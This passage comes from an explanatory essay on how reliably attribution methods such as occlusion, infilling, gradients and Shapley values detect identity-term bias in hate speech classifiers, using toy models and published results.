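This weakens the ranking of words that Kennedy and colleagues used as evidence of bias. About a quarter of the Gab posts behind that ranking were hateful. The share was probably higher among posts that mentioned Jews or Muslims, so the high ranks of "jews" and "muslim" may partly reflect correct use of those words in hateful posts. Varying the surrounding words reduces this problem only if the language model generates enough harmless contexts. The problem does not affect the false positives on newspaper text, because none of those texts were hate speech.

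One remedy is to average over harmless posts alone, where nothing in the definition of hate speech justifies a large score. The identity term then scores 2 in Model A, 3.5 in the third classifier and 5 in Model B, which is the right order. Wang and colleagues did something similar, comparing groups' average attribution scores separately for texts a model labeled toxic and texts it labeled harmless. The differences predicted gaps in error rates no better than chance. But they split the texts by the model's own label, so harmless comments it had wrongly flagged were averaged together with truly toxic ones. Splitting by the correct label requires people to label the posts, and a researcher who has those labels can also count the false positives directly.

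## The objection that occlusion tests the model on unnatural text

Every occlusion score compares a real sentence with one that nobody would write, even when the scores are averaged over harmless posts. Hiding "Muslims" in "Muslims live here" leaves a verb without a subject. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The objection is that the hate score may fall because the sentence is damaged, regardless of which word is missing.

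Harbecke and Alt illustrate this with an imagined classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Hiding almost any word breaks the grammar and turns the label negative, so nearly every word seems to matter. In a negative review, breaking the grammar leaves the label unchanged, so no word seems to matter.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in which a film review classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. On the scale of the hate score, these are drops of 1.75 and 0.09, so almost all of the comma's apparent importance came from the padding token.

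An occlusion score therefore mixes two effects:

occlusion score = [s(x) − s(natural text without the word)] + [s(natural text without the word) − s(text with a hole)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the word, and the second is the effect of the damage. Suppose Model A, the toy classifier that responds to context, also subtracts 2 from the hate score of any text with a gap in it. In "I hate Muslims", the occlusion score of "Muslims" rises from 5 to 7, and "I" scores 2 although the model doesn't use it. If the model added 2 for a gap instead, "Muslims" would score only 3, so damage can also hide a classifier's reliance on a word.

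The objection is weaker when a researcher compares two groups. If hiding "Muslims" and hiding "Christians" leave the same broken sentence, the broken sentence affects both scores equally, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. The objection matters most when someone treats the size of a single score as evidence of bias.

### What a classifier learns about blanks

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept part of the case for occlusion. They say that, for one trained classifier, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the drop in output. But they worry that readers misunderstand the result. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. If the data contained no blanks, the classifier's response to a blank depends on other things,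 such as the random numbers that training started from. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so every word's occlusion score depends on the classifier's output for that token, which no training example helped to set. A hate speech classifier of the same design could be trained twice from different random starts. Both versions might give "gay" a hate score of 2, while one gives the mask token −2 and the other gives it 1. The occlusion score of "gay" would then be 4 in the first and 1 in the second, even though the two might agree on every real word.

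Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens to find out which reduces accuracy most: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the rest of the network from using them, and filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews and on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each classifier with ten random seeds, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how often the label was still correct.

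The mask token and the blocking method gave the highest accuracy. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points less accurate than mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking. Filling the gaps was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how natural the altered text is for the classifier. This is reasonable for comparing blanks but less fair to filled gaps, because a new word such as "great" or "dull" can cause a wrong prediction while being perfectly natural.

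Their remedy is to put blanks in the training data. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens, with the same label as the original. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on inference examples with missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between types of blank. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

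This remedy has a side effect for hate speech. Suppose the training data contains "I hate Muslims", labeled "hate", and "I hate Mondays", labeled "not hate". Both can produce the copy "I hate ___", once with each label, so the classifier learns to give that copy a hate probability close to the share of its originals that were hateful. If most such sentences in the dataset are abusive, the blank itself becomes a sign of abuse. Hiding "Muslims" then lowers the hate score less, however strongly the classifier relies on the word.

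The remedy also requires retraining, which an outside auditor of a commercial service can't do. Even a developer who retrains a classifier is then explaining a new one. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this point about a similar method that adapts a model to altered inputs. They argue that an audit should examine the model people use.

The objection is also weaker when only one word is missing than when many are. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted a single token from each text in three datasets, and BERT's accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.9 points. When they removed about half the tokens, as LIME does on average, accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points. But the hate score can change a lot even when accuracy barely does. The padding token that lowered the score by 1.75, for example, didn't change the label.

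### Filling the gap with likely words

Infilling keeps the classifier unchanged and tries to avoid the hole. A language model suggests words that could plausibly stand in the gap, and the researcher averages the classifier's output over them:

infilling score of word i = f(x) − Σ over words v of P(v | rest of text) × f(x with v in place of word i)

Here f is the probability of the chosen label and P is the probability that the language model gives to each replacement. Harbecke and Alt published this version in April 2020 and used BERT to suggest the replacements. Kim and colleagues published theirs that October. They average the probabilities the same way, convert the average to log-odds and subtract it from the log-odds of the original prediction. To save time, they leave out replacements with a probability below 0.00001. They point out that Sampling and Occlusion doesn't solve the problem,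 because it still replaces the scored word with padding.

Infilling can find effects that deletion misses. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 replacements for "forced". With "cold" or "old", the classifier still labeled the review negative, but with "beautiful" or "wonderful" it gave a negative label a probability below 0.001. "Forced" therefore got a high infilling score, even though deleting it had little effect because the remaining words were negative enough by themselves.

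Infilling and deletion often give different scores. Harbecke and Alt found average correlations between the two of 0.60 on an inference task, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlation was probably lowest on the last task because deleting a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. These figures don't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to test this.

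Kim and colleagues compared word rankings from infilling, padding and unknown-word tokens. They replaced each ranking's highest-scoring words in film reviews one by one until 20% were gone, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. It fell fastest with infilling's ranking. Infilling also gave lower average scores to words that annotators had marked as neutral, 0.053 compared with 0.175 for padding. This fits the idea that padding exaggerates the importance of words that don't matter.

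### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues reproduced the first of these results but noticed that the infilling method and the test both used BERT to generate the replacement words. They repeated the comparison and added plain deletion, both as a competing method and as a second way of running the test. Lower numbers in the table mean that confidence fell faster.

| Task | How the test removes words | Infilling | Deletion |
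|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Inference | BERT replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Inference | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Deletion and infilling each score better when the test removes words the same way they do, so the test can't show which is better. Pham and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked words from every film review and retrained the classifier on what was left. The better a ranking identifies the important words, the less accurate the new classifier should be. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for the deletion ranking, 76.2% for infilling and 89.2% for a random choice. The small difference between deletion and infilling was statistically significant here, but not in the five other versions of the experiment. The evidence therefore doesn't show that infilling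 is better for single words.

One reason is that the language model often guesses the hidden word. The original word is then one of its own replacements, and substituting a word for itself changes nothing. Writing P(w) for the probability that the language model gives the original word, the formula becomes:

infilling score = [1 − P(w)] × [f(x) − average f over the other replacements]

If P(w) is 0.81, the score can't exceed 0.19, even if replacing the word with any other would take the classifier's output from 1 to 0. Kim and colleagues' conversion to log-odds removes this particular limit, but the score still approaches zero as P(w) approaches 1.

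BERT is good at guessing hidden words. Pham and colleagues found that its top guess was correct 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in inference examples and 65% in longer reading passages. When it was correct, it gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. It also guessed 41% of the words that people had marked as important to a film review's meaning, so its success wasn't limited to words like "the" and "of".

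In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's attribution score was almost zero. Pham and colleagues then randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer three times, and the score stayed near zero each time, which suggests that it depends more on how predictable the word is than on how the classifier uses it.

### What infilling does to identity terms

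Identity terms are often predictable too. In "The ___ family prayed at the mosque", a language model would probably fill the blank with "Muslim", so the word would get a low infilling score even if the classifier flags the sentence because of that word.

The language model can also replace one group's name with another. Suppose that for "I hate ___" it gives "Muslims" a probability of 20%, other groups' names 50%, and words such as "Mondays" 30%. Both toy classifiers give this sentence a hate score of 3 with any group's name and −2 without one. For simplicity, we can average hate scores instead of probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.5. The infilling score is then 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, although removing the mention of a group would lower the hate score by 5.

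In "___ live here", the language model might fill the blank with a group's name only 10% of the time and with words such as "people" or "foxes" the rest of the time. "Muslims" would then get an infilling score of 4.5 in Model B, the toy classifier that always adds 5 for an identity term. The same word in the same classifier gets 1.5 in one sentence and 4.5 in the other only because the language model fills the two blanks differently.

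If the language model filled the gap only with group names, infilling would work like a swap test, measuring whether it matters which group the text names. Model B would then score zero everywhere, even though it flags every harmless mention. If the language model produced slurs, the average hate score could be higher than the original, and "Muslims" would get a negative score, as if it made the sentence look less hateful. Training the language model only on harmless text, as Balkır and colleagues did, makes slurs less likely, but the score still depends on how often group names appear in that position in harmless text.

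A researcher can limit these problems by choosing replacements carefully. In a harmless sentence such as "Muslims live here", replacing "Muslims" with "people", "students" or "neighbours" keeps the grammar intact and removes the reference to a protected group. This takes more work than hiding a word, because someone has to find replacements that suit each sentence.

### When two identity terms do the same work

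Natural replacements don't solve the redundancy problem from the "1 OR 1" example, in which either of two words is enough by itself. Let M1 be 1 if a text contains "gay" and 0 otherwise, let M2 be 1 if it contains "lesbian" and 0 otherwise, and let the classifier be:

s = −3 + 6 × max(M1, M2)

"Gay and lesbian couples live here" gets a hate score of 3, so the classifier wrongly flags it. Hiding either "gay" or "lesbian" leaves the score at 3, so both words have an occlusion score of zero, even though the classifier relies only on them.

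Infilling gives the same result, because "lesbian" is still there whatever replaces "gay". Swapping one term at a time also fails, since "Straight and lesbian couples live here" still scores 3. A single word can cause the same problem if it appears twice, as in "black against black".

Hiding both terms together lowers the hate score from 3 to −3, so their joint score is 6. This is a simple check for a researcher who already has a list of identity terms. It doesn't divide the 6 between the two terms, and it misses reliance on words outside the list. If the classifier responded to "couples" in the same way, hiding the two listed terms would again change nothing.

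Shapley values split the 6 equally without needing a list, so "gay" and "lesbian" each get 3. With six interchangeable terms, each would get only 1, so a reader should add up the scores of all the identity terms in a text before deciding that the classifier hardly uses them.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested for this problem in language models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The instructions contained a planted rule, such as one to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained "velvet" or "cobalt", and the note contained both words. Delaunay had written the rule and so knew the correct attribution whenever a model followed it.

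With two interchangeable trigger words, 71% of occlusion's two highest-ranked words were triggers. With three, the figure was 64%. Shapley values estimated from up to 512 combinations of missing words reached 100% in both cases. LIME reached 89% with two triggers but only 57% with three, so using many combinations doesn't guarantee success. When the rule required both words, occlusion found them every time, because removing either one changed the answer.

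Part of this failure may come from measuring probabilities. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two warning signs lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Occlusion based on the hate score would show that drop clearly, but it would still show no effect in the "gay and lesbian" example, where the hate score itself doesn't change.

The original objection applies again to Shapley values, because computing them requires texts with many missing words. Infilling may be more useful here than it is for single words. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's texts with BERT's suggestions, LIME's rankings did slightly better in the retraining test, but they didn't match the words people had marked as important any more closely.

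### Which blank to use

Delaunay also compared methods on ordinary inference examples and medical notes by removing the top-ranked words and measuring the drop in probability. In all four comparisons, the probability fell less with occlusion's rankings than with those from LIME or the Shapley estimates. In one of them, the average drop was 0.59 for occlusion, 0.66 for the other two methods and 0.20 for words chosen at random. This test removes several words at once, so it probably favours methods that do the same. Pham and colleagues found a similar effect for deletion and infilling.

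Occlusion did best on a different test, which used warning signs planted in the medical notes, such as very low blood pressure. About 55% of occlusion's top-ranked words were in the sentences with those signs, compared with about 48% for the Shapley estimates. Occlusion's main weakness therefore seems to be redundancy, which may be a problem in a long post about several groups but usually isn't in a harmless sentence with one identity term.

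Replacing words with the text "[MASK]" instead of deleting them made the results less clear. In the comparison above, the average drop for occlusion's top words shrank from 0.59 to 0.53, while the drop for random words grew from 0.20 to 0.30. The placeholder made unimportant words look more important, as we would expect if the damage objection is right.

A blank that suits one classifier can be a poor choice for another, so this need not contradict Hase and colleagues, who found the mask token to be one of the best blanks. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, whose original training used mask tokens. Delaunay's models are based on Qwen, which learned to predict the next token and was not trained on mask tokens. Basu and Chakraborty found the same pattern with GPT-2, which also learned to predict the next token.

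Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing tokens affects evaluations of attribution methods. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then checked how often these top tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. Across seven language models and four tasks, switching between deletion and replacement reversed the conclusion about attention scores in 5 of 28 cases. In the most extreme case, the top tokens beat random sets 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement.

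In 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the top-ranked tokens did worse than random ones. Basu and Chakraborty tested scores based on attention and gradients, so these failures don't show that occlusion ranks words badly. But their advice to remove words in at least two ways and compare the results with those for random words also applies to occlusion. In the version of Model A that subtracts 2 for a hole, "Muslims" scores 7 and the irrelevant word "I" scores 2, and the difference, 5, is the correct effect of the identity term. In a real classifier, the damage from a hole varies from word to word, so a researcher would need to compare the term with several words of the same grammatical type.

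Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set a stricter standard, under which an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions. "Agreement" means that the scores correctly predict what happens when the input changes. "Validity" means that the model's training covered that kind of change. Occlusion with an arbitrary blank fails validity because the result depends on how the model handles unfamiliar input.

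Madsen and colleagues meet the validity condition by training an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text with random tokens missing, so blanks are normal input for it. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The approach is therefore practical for new models, but it doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use.

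Validity also seems too strict to require for every use of occlusion. If hiding "gay" in a harmless sentence changes the label, while hiding any other word by several different methods barely moves the hate score, damage to the sentence is unlikely to explain the change. A blank that the model is familiar with also wouldn't solve the problem of redundancy. In "Gay and lesbian couples live here", both identity terms have occlusion scores of zero, which correctly predict no change in the hate score when either term alone is missing. The sum of the scores predicts no change when both are missing, but the hate score falls by 6. The scores therefore fail the agreement condition, however well the model handles blanks.

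## The objection that gradient scores depend on arbitrary choices

Gradient methods seem to avoid the problem of damaged sentences, because they leave the text whole. They also need much less computation than occlusion, which is why Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used gradient × input to estimate how much deleting each word would lower a model's confidence. Choosing words to remove by this estimate gave the same results as trying every deletion.

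But Feng and colleagues only needed to find the word with the least effect. Someone looking for bias usually cares about the size of the score, and a gradient-based estimate of that size can be badly wrong.

### Saturation

Model A, the toy classifier that responds to context, gives "I hate Muslims" a hate score of 3 and a probability of 0.953. The gradient of the hate score for the identity term is 5. The gradient of the probability is much smaller:

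gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of s = 0.0452 × 5 ≈ 0.23

Hiding the word lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.119, a drop of 0.83. The gradient is small because the probability is already close to 1, where the curve is almost flat, an effect researchers call saturation.

Saturation can also reverse a comparison between texts:

| Sentence (Model A) | Gradient of the probability | Drop in probability when the term is hidden |
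|---|---|---|
| I hate Muslims | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Muslims live here | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Model A relies on "Muslims" less in the harmless sentence than in the hateful one. The gradients suggest the opposite, which would be worrying.

Using the hate score instead of the probability solves this problem, since the gradients are then 5 and 2. This doesn't change rankings within a text, because p(1 − p) is the same for every word. But a network can also level off internally, before it produces a hate score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, setting it to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients give the correct score of 1, because the gradient averages 0.5 over the path from 0 to 2 (1 over the first half and 0 over the second), and this is multiplied by the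 distance of 2.

### Points where there are no words

A classifier has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the points between those vectors don't correspond to any token. The gradient for "Muslims" measures how the classifier's output changes with a tiny step away from that word's vector. A researcher wants to know how the output would change if "Christians" or "students" replaced the word. That is a much larger change to the vector, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

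Integrated gradients cover a longer distance, but they follow a straight line. At each point on it, every word's vector is the same fraction of the way, say 40%, from the baseline to the real word. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, describe a variant that bends the path to keep it close to real words. They left it out of their tests because it had brought no consistent improvement on RoBERTa. The objection is right in principle, but bending the path doesn't seem to help much.

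The choice of baseline matters more, because it sets the total that the scores must add up to. Suppose the classifier gives "I hate Muslims" a hate score of 3, a baseline of padding tokens a score of −3, and a baseline of mask tokens a score of 1. The word scores then add up to 6 with the padding baseline but only 2 with the mask baseline, although the text and the classifier are the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero, but more than one baseline can pass that check. They use a vector of zeros, and another option is the average of all the word vectors. Madsen and colleagues use the mask token's vector for their model, which learned to treat masks as missing information. They point out that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding that way.

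### A test with a planted word

To compare these choices, researchers need a classifier whose most important word they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made such classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a shortcut in the training data. They enlarged a set of comments labeled for toxicity and two sets of film reviews by 20% each, adding texts that contained an invented token. One token always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. Classifiers trained on this data were almost always correct on new texts containing the tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance on those texts, so the others must have relied on the shortcut.

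The table shows how often each method scored the planted token highest in the toxicity data, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older network.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 99% | 37% |
| Gradient, signed average | 41% | 59% |
| Gradient × input | 41% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 41% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 69% | 100% |
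| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 36% | 100% |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100% | 100% |

For BERT, the best baseline also depended on the data. On short film reviews, the padding baseline found the token 79% of the time and the mask baseline 71%. On long reviews, the mask baseline found it 99% of the time and the padding baseline only 28%. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 barely changed the results for any of these baselines, so a poor approximation of the integral didn't cause the differences.

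Bastings and colleagues did not test occlusion, but they did test LIME, which also removes words. LIME did very well here. When the label depended on two tokens appearing together, however, LIME ranked only 59% of those tokens in its top two, while ranking by the length of the gradient vector put 99% of them there. Gradients are therefore not always worse than methods that remove words.

### From a vector to one number

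For BERT, the two versions of the same method that differ most in the table are two ways of summarising the same gradient. Each word's gradient is a list of several hundred numbers, which the researcher has to turn into one score. Positive and negative numbers can cancel out in a signed average but not in the vector length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, and the gradient is (3, −3) for "gay" and (1, 1) for "people". The signed averages are 0 and 1, so a researcher who used them would conclude that the classifier ignores the identity term. The lengths are 4.2 and 1.4, so a researcher who used those would suspect bias, because "gay" seems to matter three times as much as "people".

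The signed average reflects how the output would change if every number in the word's vector rose by the same small amount. There is no reason to expect this to resemble removing or replacing the word. The gradient's length gives the largest change that a tiny step of fixed size could cause. This makes it good at finding words the output is sensitive to, but like other unsigned scores, it can't show whether "gay" raises or lowers the hate score. Gradient × input keeps the sign and has a clearer meaning, since it estimates the effect of moving the word's vector to zero, but on BERT it did no better than the signed average.

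The LSTM results show that vector length isn't always the safer choice. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its design lets information skip layers. They also give a real example from a BERT film review classifier. Gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier had linked the name to a label could have found support for either answer, and the same could happen with "Muslim". Wang and colleagues also say that signed averages did poorly at finding biased predictions because the sign is hard to get right.

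Other comparisons favour integrated gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues chose this method for a RoBERTa model that measures how goal-directed a text is, and *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable of three gradient methods for large language models and models that also process images. The best method seems to depend on the network and the test, so a good result on one classifier is weak support for using the same settings on another.

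These settings can also affect how developers try to correct a model. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on shortcuts, scores words using integrated gradients with a zero baseline and vector length, then treats the highest-scoring words in each text as the shortcuts. The choice of baseline or of vector length could affect whether an identity term is among them.

### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

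Feng and colleagues developed a test called input reduction, which checks whether words with low scores are really unimportant. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much deleting each word would lower the model's confidence in its answer.
2. Delete the word with the smallest estimated effect.
3. Repeat for as long as the answer stays the same.

If the scores summarized well which words the model relies on, the words left after input reduction would explain its answer. In one example, a reading comprehension model was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a short passage. Input reduction cut the question to "did", but the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

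This was typical. A version of the procedure that searched for the shortest possible result left an average of 2.3 words in the reading questions and 1.5 in sentences from an inference task. People's scores on the reading questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the reduced versions. They preferred a reduced question to one with words deleted at random only 54% of the time.

The problem affects occlusion as well as gradients. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the team's name had the lowest gradient score, although readers need it to answer correctly because the passage mentions two teams. Feng and colleagues say that occlusion would not highlight the name either. They attribute this to the model, whose answer did not depend on the name. A low score on an identity term can likewise be accurate when a classifier's output does not depend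 on who the target is.

Scores also change as the text changes. In a question about a contest for a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest occlusion score after one deletion and the lowest after the next, although the answer stayed the same. Each score measures the effect of one deletion from one version of a text, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of several deletions.

Input reduction distinguishes the two main toy classifiers. In Model A, "I hate Muslims" shrinks to "hate Muslims", because deleting either remaining word changes the label. In Model B, which always adds 5 for an identity term, it shrinks to "Muslims". With a real network, a leftover "Muslims" would suggest reliance on the identity term but not prove it, since the "did" example shows that a model can keep its answer for no sensible reason. A tester could check whether the classifier also flags other single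 words.

The networks in these experiments are older than BERT, and training can reduce the problem. When Feng and colleagues trained the reading model to make less confident predictions on reduced questions, the average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.

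Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. For any rule based only on the scores:

worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so these methods can't guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof works because the scores also depend on what the model does far from the input, on the way to the baseline. A flexible model can therefore behave in any way near the input while its behaviour elsewhere determines the score. For example, these methods give "Muslims" the same score in "I hate Muslims" for Model A and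 the third toy classifier, although only the third classifier flags harmless mentions.

This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case, while plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data. None of these datasets contained text, and in the planted-word test integrated gradients found the token far more often than chance.

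The theorem doesn't apply to plain occlusion, which isn't complete because it double counts. Plain occlusion still can't distinguish Models A and B on "I hate Muslims". Its advantage is that the score directly measures the effect of hiding a particular word in a particular text.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs, assuming its output can't change too abruptly. Tests on text can take far fewer runs. Replacing "Muslims" in a sentence with 50 other words takes 50 and shows directly how the classifier responds to each one.

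Correlated words cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If "Muslim" and "mosque" usually appear together, a classifier could rely more on "Muslim" after one training run and more on "mosque" after the next. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores from at least 25 models and reporting ties, though their experiments mostly use tables of numbers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring correlated features as a group, which resembles hiding "gay" and "lesbian" together.

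### Methods that favour certain words

An attribution method may also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the classifier has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by giving random labels to sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of periods and commas, so that there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences at a time, with ten random seeds, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

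With no position preference, the top token would be equally likely to appear in each position. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results were from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured preferences for types of token in the same way. The table gives position preferences for the periods and commas, and token preferences for sequences in which each punctuation mark appeared once.

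| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The plain gradient had the strongest preferences in all four columns. With ModernBERT, it often chose the first token. Quirks from the networks' original training may explain some of this, but the methods gave different results for the same networks, so the networks can't be the only cause.

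The size of the preference depends heavily on the data. The plain gradient's position preference in ModernBERT was 0.66 for periods and commas but only 0.05 for the sequences of different punctuation marks. Kamp and colleagues also trained the networks to recognise statements about causes, which they learned to do almost perfectly. In texts made of three such statements, ModernBERT's preference for particular sentence positions ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP. The problem may therefore be smaller when a classifier has learned something useful, although a preference among three sentences isn't directly comparable to one among 20 tokens.

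Identity terms often come first in a sentence, as in "Muslims live here", so a method that inflates the first token's score would give them high scores even if the classifier didn't rely on them. Comparing group names in the same template removes this effect because they all occupy the same position. It doesn't remove a bias toward a particular word or show whether identity terms score higher than ordinary words.

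To check whether a score reflects the identity term itself, a researcher needs control words, such as "farmers", "students" and "neighbours", that appear in the same position, are about as common and split into the same number of tokens. If "Muslims" scores 0.40 and the controls average 0.37, nearly all of the score could come from the method or the word's place in the sentence. If the controls average 0.10, position can't explain the difference. Kamp and colleagues did not test occlusion, so whether it has similar biases is unknown, but the same comparison would reveal them.

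## Whether attribution scores pick out biased predictions and biased models

If a large attribution score on an identity term is evidence of bias, swapping the group should change the output most in the comments with the largest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 16 versions of attribution, and also tested whether average scores identify the fairest of several models.

They used comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention people by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Each comment named only one group within its category. They left out comments with slurs for a group, because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on this data, and prompted three small language models (one Llama and two Qwen) to judge whether each comment was toxic.

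### The test and its results

A comment can contain several identity terms, so the researchers used the score with the largest absolute value:

reliance(x) = a_j, where j is the identity term in x with the largest |a_j|

If a comment has two identity terms with scores of 0.10 and −0.30, its reliance is −0.30. They compared this number with the comment's individual unfairness, the change in predicted probability when the identity term is swapped. The researchers computed the correlation r between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted label. For race, this gives four correlations, which they combined into one "fairness correlation":

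fairness correlation = (|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃| + |r₄|) / 4

The table shows results for race on Civil Comments. "Length" means vector length, and "signed" means the signed average. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations. Attention scores use the weights the network uses to mix information between tokens.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
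| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion was among the best methods on both models, but its scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in unfairness on Qwen3-4B (a correlation of 0.27), compared with about 44% on the other model (a correlation of 0.66). Signed gradient averages did poorly, as they had in the planted-word test on BERT.

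Occlusion and the length-based methods also did well on the other models, on Jigsaw, and on a separate set of 1,000 tweets that two of the language models classified by sentiment. But the correlations varied a lot in size, so a good result on BERT is weak evidence that the same method will work on a language model.

Taking absolute values of the correlations before averaging makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. A method would get a high fairness correlation even if its largest scores corresponded to the least unfairness, or if the direction changed from one group to another. Someone who wants to flag suspicious comments has to know whether high or low scores indicate bias. The absolute form of occlusion is the safer choice, because a large value means that hiding the word changed the output a lot in either direction.

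Individual unfairness is also a weak standard for calling a prediction biased. On BERT, swapping the racial group changed the probability by 3.17 percentage points on average, which is usually too little to change the label. Individual unfairness also doesn't measure whether the label is correct, so it can be high for a correctly labeled comment and zero for one that is wrongly flagged.

### How much of the agreement is built in

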